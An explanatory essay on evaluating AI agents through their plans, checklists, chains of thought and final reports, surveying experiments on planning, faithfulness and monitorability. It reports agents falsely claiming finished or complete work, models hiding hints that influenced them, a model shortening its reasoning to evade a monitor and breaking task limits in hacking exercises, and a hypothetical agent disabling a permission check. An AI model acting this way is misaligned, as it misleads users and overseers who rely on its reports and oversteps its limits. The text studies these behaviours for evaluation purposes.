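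As a result, both judges can miss an unjustified change of plan. Suppose the export agent had announced that it was replacing D and E with F and G. The plan quality judge could give the original five steps full marks without seeing the change. The adherence judge could give full marks for carrying out the new steps, because it is instructed to ignore the plan's quality. The agent could therefore get two perfect scores for a run in which it dropped the test for no reason. To prevent this, one of the judges would need to see both versions of the plan and assess the change.

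### When an agent should drop a step

The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions as commitments that resist reconsideration. On his view, someone who intends to do something has settled the question and doesn't reopen it at every moment, though new information can make an old intention pointless. An agent therefore normally needs a reason to drop a step but doesn't need a new one to keep it, which is useful for judging plans. A plan that the agent reconsiders after every action gives it very little stability, even if each version is sensible.

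Computer scientists built related ideas into software agents long before language models. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, summarise the theory of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which they trace to Rao and Georgeff. *Beliefs* are the agent's picture of the world, *desires* are goals it might pursue, and *intentions* are the desires it has committed to. Work in this tradition usually allows an agent to drop an intention once it has achieved it, believes it can't achieve it, or no longer has a reason to pursue it.

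In the export example, these grounds distinguish two omissions that look the same in the coverage score. E would have lost its purpose if the tool generated the user guide automatically. None of the three grounds covers D, unless the agent discovered, for example, that it had no access to the largest report. Even then, the test would still have a purpose, and one would expect the agent to try a smaller report instead of abandoning the test.

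Lawton and colleagues built a language-model agent with explicit rules for changing plans. One of their questions is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run from the Earth to the Moon at his record pace. The agent handles it as follows:

1. It turns the question into an intention, with a condition for success: the final answer is known.
2. It finds or writes a plan. Here the steps are to look up Kipchoge's pace, look up the distance, calculate the time, round it and give the answer.
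3. It attaches a check to each step. The check on looking up the distance, for instance, is that a value for the distance is now known.
4. It carries out a step and applies the check. If the check fails, the program records the failure and returns to step 2 for another plan.
5. It stops when the condition for success holds or it has used up its allowed number of cycles.

Here the plan can change several times while the intention stays the same. Each change follows a recorded failure, so an evaluator can see why the plan changed, which an ordinary to-do list doesn't show. The rules are too narrow for many real tasks, since an agent may find a better route before anything has failed. The checks can also be weak. For example, a check that the distance is "known" passes even if the value is wrong.

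On 53 of GAIA's easiest questions, the agent, using the small model Qwen3-8B, answered only about 5 in a single pass and about 7 when it could try again with an improved plan. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame unreliable web search and poor use of tools for the low scores. The system is more useful as an example of a clear replanning rule than as evidence that such rules improve results.

Separating the intention from the plan also suggests that an evaluator can hold an agent firmly to the results promised in its first plan and loosely to the methods. A short explanation is enough if the agent writes the export function in a different file than planned, but the evaluator should expect a much better reason if the agent no longer intends to show that the export works. Many plans mix results and methods in the same sentence, so someone has to separate them, ideally before looking at what the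 agent did.

### Checking against every version

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the first plan and the last checklist. With a complete log, they can make three comparisons:

| Comparison | What it finds in the export example |
|---|---|
| Each action with the item that was current at the time | Whether the agent started F while D or E was still current |
| Each list with the one before | When D and E disappeared, and whether the agent gave a reason |
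| The final list with the initial plan | That the agent finished without testing or documenting the export |

Comparing the first and last versions is useful even if every change in between looked harmless. An agent might reword D from "test the export on the largest report" to "test the export on a large report", then to "test the export", and finally to "run the export once". An evaluator might accept each of these small edits, but the first and last versions are obviously different tests.

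Comparing only the first and last versions misses items that were added and later deleted. An agent could add an important item after reading the code, such as "keep the old file format working", and delete it an hour later. Only the versions in between would show that the agent had recognised the problem and then abandoned it.

Most of the work is in checking the actions. A run with 200 actions and 12 versions of the list, including the initial plan, would need 11 comparisons between successive lists and one between the first and the last. A program can find most additions and deletions, but a person or an LLM judge has to recognise when two differently worded items mean the same thing. Comparing every action with its current item could take another 200 judgements. If the judge wrongly objected to 5% of sound actions, it would raise about ten false alarms in a run where every action was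 sound.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* raises the same two concerns about using LLM judges during a run. Developers must decide how often to call them, and judges miss real problems and report false ones. Developers could save money by calling the judge once for each version of the list and showing it all the actions taken under that version. This would reduce the 200 judgements to 12, but each would cover about 17 actions, so a small departure would be easier to overlook. Developers could also compare the lists first and examine the actions closely only around unexplained changes. That would work well for finding out what happened to D and E, but it would miss an agent that never updated its list.

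An incoherent run would pass all three comparisons if the agent updated its list just before every action. Each change would count as a revision and each action would match the current item, but the list would do little more than describe what the agent was about to do. An evaluator could detect this by recording how long each item had been in place before the agent began work on it. An item added one action earlier has had almost no chance to constrain the agent's behaviour, whereas D had been in place since the start.

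The comparisons also cannot reveal a requirement that the agent never listed. If the user asked for exports to leave out customers' addresses and the agent forgot this from the start, only the user's request would reveal the omission.

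## Whether stating a plan improves results

An evaluator who has every version of a plan can check whether the agent followed it, but not whether writing it made any difference. If the agent that built the export feature would have taken the same actions without a plan, the evaluator learns little about how it works from a match between plan and actions, and a mismatch might mean only that the plan described the work inaccurately. A bad plan or a dropped step becomes a plausible cause of a bad result if the plan does influence the agent's actions.

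The obvious test is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a plan. The success rate only roughly measures the plan's effect, because a plan can help with some tasks and hurt with others, or change how the agent works without changing the result. How long the runs last and where they end are also worth comparing.

A plan can help an evaluator check an agent's work even if it doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed. For example, one step in the export plan was to test the export on the largest report. An evaluator who has the plan can notice if the agent skipped that test. Without the plan, the evaluator can compare the work only with the user's request, which may not mention a test.

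### A persistent checklist, on and off

Fan and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, using their `update_plan` to-do tool. In the "off" condition, they removed the tool, the instructions to plan, the reminders and the copy of the list that the harness shows the model before each turn. Everything else stayed the same. They tested Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with one run per task.

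| Model | SWE-bench success, off → on | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench success, off → on | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

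The checklist nearly doubled the weakest model's success on SWE-bench Verified. Of the eight differences in success, only this one was statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, the same model solved four more tasks with the checklist. For the two strongest models, success fell slightly on both benchmarks, but the cost on SWE-bench Verified fell by 30% for Nemotron-3 550B and 32% for Mistral.

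The trajectories show that the weak model gained because fewer of its runs ended before it edited the code. Without the checklist, its median run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 5 turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended without an edit. In most of those runs, the model was still looking for the relevant code when it stopped. With the checklist, the median run lasted 40 turns and only 27.8% ended without an edit.

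The model solved more issues because it attempted more repairs, but the repairs themselves don't seem to have improved. The share of runs that reached an edit rose from about 31% to 72%, while the share of those runs that solved the issue fell from about 43% to 35%. Perhaps the checklist mainly kept the model going on harder issues that it would otherwise have abandoned.

The effect might not depend on having a plan. The harness showed the model a list of unfinished items before every turn, and a plain reminder that the task was unfinished might have worked as well. Fan and colleagues didn't test such a reminder or compare the agents' actions with their lists, so their experiment shows that the whole checklist routine affects behaviour, but not that the content of any particular plan does. Adding a third condition in which the model sees a list written for a different issue could separate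 the two.

The strong models already persisted without a checklist, and with one they stopped sooner. The median run on SWE-bench Verified fell from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Most of the turns they dropped were checks they would otherwise have made after editing the code. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant because success hardly changed.

In unsolved runs, an LLM judge identified the first stage at which the agent went wrong. The published percentages imply that adding the checklist raised the number of runs that reached the right lines of code but produced a wrong patch from about 93 to about 111 for Nemotron-3 550B, and from about 87 to 95 for Mistral. More checking might have caught some of those patches, though single runs can easily differ by this much through chance.

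Another result suggests that the checklist may have slightly reduced the larger models' accuracy. Fan and colleagues also ran each model on SWE-bench Verified in 20 configurations with the checklist on, varying the size of the context window and how the harness managed it. For Nemotron-3 120B and 550B, all 20 scored lower than the one configuration without a checklist. For Mistral, one tied with it and none did better. These are not 20 independent tests, because every configuration used the same 500 issues, but if the checklist made no difference, at least a few would probably have done better.

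Fan and colleagues conclude that planning helps weaker models succeed and makes stronger ones cheaper to run. The evidence that it helps weaker models comes from one model. Nemotron-3 120B, the next size up, was more likely to finish without making an edit when it had a checklist (24.4% of runs, compared with 15.6% without one). The checklist also raised its costs on SWE-bench Verified and lowered them on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues tested only one planning prompt, one planning tool and one context setting, so another checklist might have different effects.

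Even so, a strong agent's checklist seems to affect its behavior, because the agent stops earlier when it has one. The agent probably treats a fully ticked list as a signal to finish. An evaluator should therefore check whether the list includes a proper test, since the agent may never run a test that isn't on it.

### A to-do tool on short tasks

A smaller experiment, in *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025), uses tasks with less for a checklist to track. They come from constraint programming, in which a programmer describes the conditions a solution must meet and a program called a solver finds one. The agent reads a problem in ordinary language, describes it in Python, runs the solver and corrects its mistakes. A strong model solves most of the problems in only a few attempts.

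The optional to-do tool, `todo_write`, is much like Fan and colleagues' tool, except that the harness doesn't show the list again before each turn, because the agent's earlier updates all stay in its context.

Szeider chose 20 easy and 20 hard problems, based on how long Claude Sonnet 4.5 took to solve them. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then attempted each problem three times with the tool and three times without.

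| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems: successful runs | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Easy problems: average tokens | 15,000 | 44,000 |
| Easy problems: average time | 18 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Hard problems: successful runs | 52 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Hard problems: average tokens | 209,000 | 295,000 |

On the easy problems, the agent used almost three times as many tokens with the list and succeeded one more time. It was already solving nearly all of them, so it had little room to improve. On the hard problems, it used about 41% more tokens with the list and succeeded seven fewer times. Szeider suggests that keeping the list distracted the agent from some problems, and leaves the tool off by default.

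The drop from 52 to 45 is weaker evidence than it looks, because three problems account for nine lost successes. They are a basketball schedule, a crew assignment, and the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The agent solved each three times without the tool and never with it. Across all 20 hard problems, it did worse with the tool on five, better on three and the same on twelve.

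Results for the basketball schedule also vary without the tool. In Szeider's separate comparison of six models, apparently run with the tool off, Haiku 4.5 solved this problem only once in three attempts. If its success rate without the tool is between one in three and three in three, the tool may have caused only part of the fall to zero.

The token counts suggest more than one kind of failure. On the basketball problem, the agent used far fewer tokens with the tool (181,000, down from 752,000), so it may have stopped too soon, as Fan and colleagues' strong models may sometimes have done. On the river puzzle, it used more than four times as many tokens with the tool as without it and still failed. The tool did help with a puzzle called crossfig, which the agent solved twice with it and never without it. The number of successes changed by two or more on both the longest problem and the most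 familiar puzzle, but in opposite directions, so it would be hard to predict from the task alone whether the tool will help.

### Four ways to write a plan for the web

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planning enables web agents to do tasks they otherwise can't. Five models, each running an agent with no planning step, first attempted each of 381 WebArena tasks five times. All 25 attempts succeeded on 14 tasks, and all 25 failed on 158. The paper then used these 158 "hard" tasks to test its planning system, PlanAhead.

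In PlanAhead, a planner sees the user's request and a screenshot of the first page, and writes a plan once. An executor then receives the plan with each new page and can take up to 30 actions. The planner writes in one of four formats:

- **Sequential:** a numbered list of subgoals.
- **Checklist:** an unordered list of requirements.
- **Pseudocode:** a rough program with conditions and loops.
- **Narrative:** a paragraph of instructions.

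The checklist describes how things should stand when the agent has finished, so it is an end-to-end plan in the form of requirements. For a request to sign up for a newsletter, the example in the planner's instructions has items such as "the email input field is filled with a valid email address". The list isn't a running checklist in the sense used so far, because nobody ticks its items or adds new ones. It would suit an evaluator well, because each requirement can be checked on the page.

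Each combination of planner, executor and format attempted every task $R = 5$ times. Let $T$ be the number of tasks, $A$ the set of tasks that the agent solved at least once, and $s_t$ its number of successes on task $t$. Zambrano and colleagues split the ordinary success rate into two factors:

$$\text{achievement} = \frac{|A|}{T}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|A|\,R} \sum_{t \in A} s_t, \qquad \text{success rate} = \text{achievement} \times \text{consistency}.$$

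With five attempts, consistency can't be lower than 20%, because it only includes tasks the agent solved at least once.

The next table lists achievement, then consistency, for runs that used the same model as planner and executor. The last row shows, for comparison, a single agent that writes a new sequential plan at every step.

| Plan | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
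| Sequential | 5.1%, 42% | 2.5%, 85% | 5.7%, 53% |
| Checklist | 4.4%, 35% | 5.1%, 75% | 7.6%, 58% |
| Pseudocode | 4.4%, 34% | 3.2%, 80% | 8.2%, 43% |
| Narrative | 5.1%, 75% | 3.8%, 63% | 7.6%, 73% |
| New plan at every step | 5.1%, 42% | 5.1%, 55% | 9.5%, 39% |

Zambrano and colleagues conclude that fixed plans give more consistent results than plans rewritten at every step. This holds in every plan format for Qwen and Gemini, but only for narrative plans with GPT-4.1-mini. Higher consistency can also come with fewer successes. Qwen's consistency was 85% with fixed sequential plans, from 17 successes across the four tasks it solved at least once, and 55% when it rewrote its plan at every step, from 22 successes across eight tasks. The two conditions also differ in who wrote the plans, since a separate planner wrote the fixed ones and the agent choosing the actions wrote the changing ones.

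The agents that rewrote their plans sometimes lost track of their own progress. One agent, asked to reduce a product's price by 10%, worked out the right price and typed it in, but instead of saving it, kept reducing it until it ran out of steps. Another, asked for walking directions, planned to choose walking as the mode of travel, click "Go" and read off the time. It assumed it had clicked "Go" when it hadn't, then waited for results until the run ended. Neither plan prevented the failure, but in the second run, an evaluator could find the fault immediately by comparing the plan with the log.

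Executors and evaluators may also benefit from different plans. The instructions for sequential, checklist and pseudocode plans all require the planner to leave out steps that confirm other steps. This keeps the plans short, but an evaluator might learn more from the omitted steps than from those that remain.

No format was best for every model. The clearest pattern was that Qwen, as executor, solved more tasks with checklists than with any other format, whichever of the three models wrote the checklists. The other differences were often only one or two tasks out of 158.

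### Does planning deserve the credit?

Different combinations solved different tasks, and together they solved 45 of the 158 at least once. Because the agent without a plan had failed all of these tasks, Zambrano and colleagues attribute every success to planning.

That doesn't follow, because an agent can fail 25 times without having a success rate of zero. If it has probability $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of failing 25 times in a row is $(1-p)^{25}$, which is 78% for $p = 1\%$ and 28% for $p = 5\%$. A task that the agent would solve once in a hundred attempts will therefore usually end up in the hard set. The planning agents then made 195 attempts at each task across all combinations. At the same 1% rate, there is an 86% chance that at least one of those attempts would succeed, even if the plans had no effect.

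Zambrano and colleagues' figures show that models failed some "hard" tasks only through bad luck. The number of tasks with no successes fell from 188 after one attempt per model to 158 after five, and it was still falling. They acknowledge that more runs might shrink the set further. They also point out that their confidence intervals for achievement lie above zero. But if the agent without a plan had tried again and solved a few tasks, its interval could lie above zero too.

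Chance probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4.1-mini's success on the eight hard tasks it solved with its own narrative plans. If every hard task had a 1% success rate, five new attempts at each would also solve about eight tasks at least once, but nearly all of them only once, for a consistency of about 20%. The actual consistency was 75%. An agent that could solve a task three times out of four without a plan would have only about a 0.1% chance of failing it five times in a row.

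The plan wasn't the only change that could explain the difference. A second call to a model had examined the first page, and the executor always chose its most likely action, whereas the agent without a plan chose with some randomness. To isolate the plan's effect, Zambrano and colleagues would need new runs without a plan on the same 158 tasks, with the same executor settings, but they report none. Five runs with each of the three models would take 2,370 attempts, about a third as many as a single format needed across all nine pairs of planner and executor.

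Comparing two planners avoids this problem because both conditions include a plan. When Gemini executed sequential plans, its achievement rate was 5.7% (9 tasks) with its own plans and 10.7% (17 tasks) with GPT-4.1-mini's. This suggests that a plan's content can matter, but it is the largest such difference for Gemini. In every other plan format, switching between these two planners changed the total by at most three tasks.

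The choice of hard tasks also hides any harm from planning, because an agent that failed 25 times can only improve. Zambrano and colleagues checked the 14 easy tasks and found that planning rarely caused a failure, although some executors got stuck looking for the exact words in a detailed plan. They did not test planning on the other 209 tasks, which the agent without a plan sometimes solved. A planning agent could solve ten more of the hard tasks and ten fewer of the others, and its overall success rate would be the same.

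### How often to plan

*Learning When to Plan* varies how often an agent plans: never, at every step, or at a fixed interval of several steps. The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B in two game-like environments. In one, the agent has to reach a target by moving through a network, but can see only the part near it. The other, Crafter, is a simplified Minecraft-style game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and survives attacks.

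Agents that planned at intermediate intervals did best in both environments. Planning at every step used the most tokens and did worse than planning less often. In the network, agents that planned at every step were also the most likely to return to where they had been two steps earlier, which suggests that they kept changing their minds. Agents that never planned also backtracked often.

The researchers describe this as a trade-off. An agent should write a new plan $p_t$ only if the expected gain over the old plan $p_{t-1}$ exceeds the cost:

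$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right] > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}, \qquad C_{\text{noise}} = k f (1 - \bar{Q}).$$

Here $V$ is the agent's expected reward from its current context $c_t$ with a given plan. The first two costs are the tokens and time spent on planning. The third is the harm from erratic behaviour, scaled by a constant $k$. It grows with the planning frequency $f$ and shrinks as the average plan quality $\bar{Q}$ approaches 1. The researchers don't calculate this harm, but they treat backtracking as a sign of it. They note that frequent planning also lengthens the context, which may distract the model from what matters.

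The formula suggests why constant replanning hurt these agents but helped Erdogan and colleagues' web agent, which did best with a new plan after every action. They had trained their planner to replan, so its plans were probably better and more stable. Llama had only been prompted to plan, and when the researchers asked it to plan "only when necessary", it tended to plan either always or never.

Training made a large difference in this study too. Two copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, were trained on 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger model. One copy learned from the plans and actions together, and the other from the same actions with the plans deleted. The copy that saw the plans got further in the game. Both copies imitated the same actions, so the plans must have contained useful information about which action to take.

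The researchers then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success in the game. An agent that had earlier been trained on plans and could choose when to plan did better than one trained only on actions. Without any such preparation, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't, so the ability to plan was harmful until the model had learned to write and use plans well. Untrained plans also lowered success in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments. The reinforcement learning results come from one small model in one game, and a current frontier model may not need the same preparation.

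The researchers also had a person write the fully trained agent's plans. In one example, the person told the agent to move east, fight a skeleton and collect some iron. Once it had done so, the person told it to go into a cave and seal the entrance with a stone for the night. The agent did this too, although no agent had built such a shelter during training. With human plans, the agent eventually completed the game by collecting a diamond, which it never did alone.

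This experiment is the most direct evidence of the group that a plan can control what an agent does, because the agent behaved differently when a person changed its plan. It followed human plans more reliably after reinforcement learning, so training can change how closely a model follows a plan. But the evidence consists of selected examples, and the person could watch the game and choose plans that suited the situation. A stricter test would start the agent many times from the same position with different plans and count how often its actions changed to match.

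## Whether a stated intent is evidence of what the agent is doing

The Crafter agent acted differently when a person rewrote its plan, so a plan can steer an agent. A plan that the agent wrote itself is harder to interpret, because the agent might act for other reasons and write a plan that happens to fit.

Suppose the coding agent that is building the export feature follows its plan to the letter. An evaluator might conclude that it really was trying to let people save any report as a spreadsheet, which is the goal it stated. That conclusion needs four premises:

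1. The agent took the steps that it marked as done.
2. The plan rules out at least some of the other things the agent could have done.
3. Carrying out the plan serves the stated goal.
4. The agent acted for the reasons that the plan gives.

Any of these can be false in a run that seems to match its plan. The agent might tick "test the export on the largest report" without running a test, and an evaluator who reads only the checklist won't notice. Or the plan might be "improve the reporting tool and check the result", which fits both a run that builds the export and one that redesigns the login page.

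A plan can also be specific, honest and harmful. The agent might write that it will switch off the permission check so that the export can read every report, and then do so. It would get a perfect adherence score while exposing private reports to anyone who clicks the button. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models exploiting flaws in their training tasks often say so in their reasoning, for example by writing "Let's hack". Anyone who reads such a plan can object to it, but an adherence score alone would not show the problem.

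Finally, the agent might write a plan to please its reader. For example, because reviewers like to see alternatives considered, it might say it will compare three spreadsheet libraries and pick the fastest. It then runs the comparison and installs the library it would have used regardless of the result, which happens to be the fastest. An evaluator with the plan and the complete log can find the missing test, the vague plan and the disabled permission check, but can't tell this comparison from a real one.

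### Prediction, reasons and completeness

A statement of intent can be accurate in three separate ways: it can predict the agent's actions, give the real reasons for them, and be complete. The plan to compare libraries predicts the actions but gives the wrong reason for the choice. If the agent also copied most of the export function from an old branch of the project and left that out of the plan, the plan would be incomplete too. A statement can also give the real reason but fail to predict the actions. For example, an agent might intend to test the largest report because large files are the most likely to break the export, but run out of budget first.

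Plan adherence tests only the prediction. A separate score for extra work might expose the copying, but comparing a plan with a log can't show why the agent chose a library. To find out, an evaluator would have to change something and run the agent again, for instance by slowing down the fastest library so that another one beat it. If the agent still installed its usual choice, speed was not the reason.

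### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers have mostly run this kind of test on exam questions. They look at the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used the following method:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C, or what looks like a leaked answer key.
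3. If the model now gives the hinted answer, the researchers infer that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for using the hints, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. Chains of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail isn't a sign that an explanation is complete.

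Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The total of 41,832 runs matches asking each model every question once without a hint and once with each kind. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints least often when they followed an answer attributed to them earlier (35.5%) or deferred to an authority (53.9%).

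Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a gap of 50 points is harder to attribute to the classification method.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no planted hints. One sign was a model arguing for the same answer to two questions when that answer couldn't be right for both. Models trained to think at length were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

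These experiments use single questions, so their percentages don't apply to agents that work for hours. The experiments do show that reasoning can support an answer and still omit what produced it. A judge that checked only whether the reasoning agreed with the answer would usually find nothing wrong.

### Private reasoning and text for the user

Many models now write private reasoning, sometimes called thinking tokens, and then a separate response for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the model gave that answer. The study searched both the reasoning and the response for words connected with the hint.

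| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Private reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely in how often they used hint words in their private reasoning but not in their answers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B used them in its private reasoning in 93.0% of its 819 cases and in none of its answers. Qwen3.5-27B used them in its private reasoning alone in 19.6% of cases.

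The method is crude. The search terms include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Some of the wrong answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint, in which case there was no influence for the model to report. But neither problem would easily produce an imbalance of 55.4% to 0.5%.

Many plans, such as OpenDev's plan files and Codex's ExecPlans, are written for someone else to read. Korbak and colleagues give a reason to trust such text less than private reasoning. Developers train a model's visible output to look helpful and harmless, but typically reward private reasoning only for leading to a good result. An agent could therefore have one plan in its private reasoning and a tidier one in its plan file. Jia and colleagues' judge accepts a plan from either place, so an evaluator should record which one the judge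 used.

### Work that agents claim but haven't done

An agent's final report to the user is the easiest statement to check, because the log shows what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. Each set fit in every model's context, and nothing prevented the agents from reading all the files. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of tool calls by the agent or its subagents.

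Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). An LLM judge then compared each report with the list of untouched files:

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs |
|---|---|
| It falsely claimed to have read everything | 409 (52.8%) |
| It didn't mention the gap | 213 (27.5%) |
| It admitted the gap | 152 (19.6%) |

Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete review misleading if it falsely claims to be complete or doesn't mention what was left out. Misleading reviews made up 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5, the best model on this measure, and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the worst. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed their review was complete about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

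The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (76.8%), but they had warned the user.

These rates probably overstate how common the problem is in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them large and intricate, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

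Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Their definition also covers miscounted files and wrong explanations of a bug, so this is not the rate at which agents invent work. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 235 overstated what real work had achieved, while only 13 misreported whether or when an action happened or what it changed.

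Most adherence checks would miss the failure in one of those cases. A user wanted changes added to a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request used a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request hadn't changed. A checklist with the items "merge", "test" and "push" would still match the log.

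Customer-service agents make similar claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 1,730 failed runs from a benchmark where agents handle flights, shop orders and phone problems. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, the agent said it had completed an action when the records showed otherwise. This happened in only 3% of the phone-support failures, where the simulated user could check the result independently. That is a reason to have something other than the agent check its work, as StructAgent does with its verifier, although the phone tasks differ in other ways too.

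Confident wording also misled the LLM judges that Advani tested, which were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best had an AUROC of 0.65, meaning it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Yang and colleagues got better results from GPT-6 Astra, which found 59.7% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them and 87.0% when given a procedure based on the kinds of error in their collection. The same group defined the errors, labelled the test reports and designed the procedure, so other people's labels would be a harder test.

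Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with the logs. All nine reports that the logs did not support claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial work conflicted with the logs. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of its final program, but the submitted file differed from every version the agent had run.

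Newer models may report their work more accurately. On coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonest reports, GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

None of these studies counted how often agents ticked off items on a running checklist that they hadn't completed, but an evaluator should be as suspicious of a tick as of a "Done" in the final report.

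### Whether long tasks force agents to write their reasoning down

The hint experiments may underestimate how much agents' written reasoning reveals, because a model can use a hint without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity* to think out loud from the *necessity* of doing so. A model that tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't need to can easily leave something out, whereas if it can't do the task without writing, an evaluator can expect at least part of the reasoning to appear in the text.

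The necessity comes from how a Transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text. Each token is processed through a fixed number of layers, each building on the results of those below it. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model outputs it as a token and then takes that token as input. A chain of reasoning with more dependent steps than the layers can handle must therefore pass through the text.

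This supports *monitorability*, the extent to which someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning and watching what it does. The text can be useful for this even if it is incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two aspects of monitorability: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer).

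The argument is weaker for plans than for private reasoning. A long task doesn't necessarily need long chains of thought. An agent that makes 300 simple edits can decide on each one separately and find out what remains by looking at the files. If it does need notes, they need to include facts such as which file comes next, but can leave out why it wants to change that file. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the text might include harmless reasoning but omit incriminating reasoning.

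GPT-6 Astra has since weakened the argument further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports that the controllability score rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. In one of OpenAI's tests, merely telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning so much that it sometimes escaped detection.

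The system card also reports that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the necessity argument, since fewer tasks now require the model to write out its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, even for a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions.

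Tasks that still require written reasoning may remain open to monitoring. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text.

Astra's reasoning can also be informative when its actions are bad. AISI put the model in simulated hacking exercises where it had a chance to attack targets outside the exercise. In a subset of runs likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the limits of its task in every chain of thought, yet often broke them. Its reasoning didn't reliably predict its actions, but it showed that the model hadn't overlooked the limits. AISI cautions that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, which may have affected its behaviour.

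Future models could reason without needing to write their reasoning down at all. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can run information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the new architecture did not cause the rise in controllability.

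### How rewarding agreement could weaken the check

A developer who finds that agents often depart from their plans might start rewarding them for following those plans. Agents could earn that reward by following good plans more closely, or by writing plans that are easier to follow.

Suppose a plan contains $k$ specific commitments, the agent keeps each with probability $q$, and it gets the reward only if it keeps all of them. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of the reward is

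$$q^k, \qquad \text{so with } q = 0.95: \quad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.95^{2} \approx 0.90.$$

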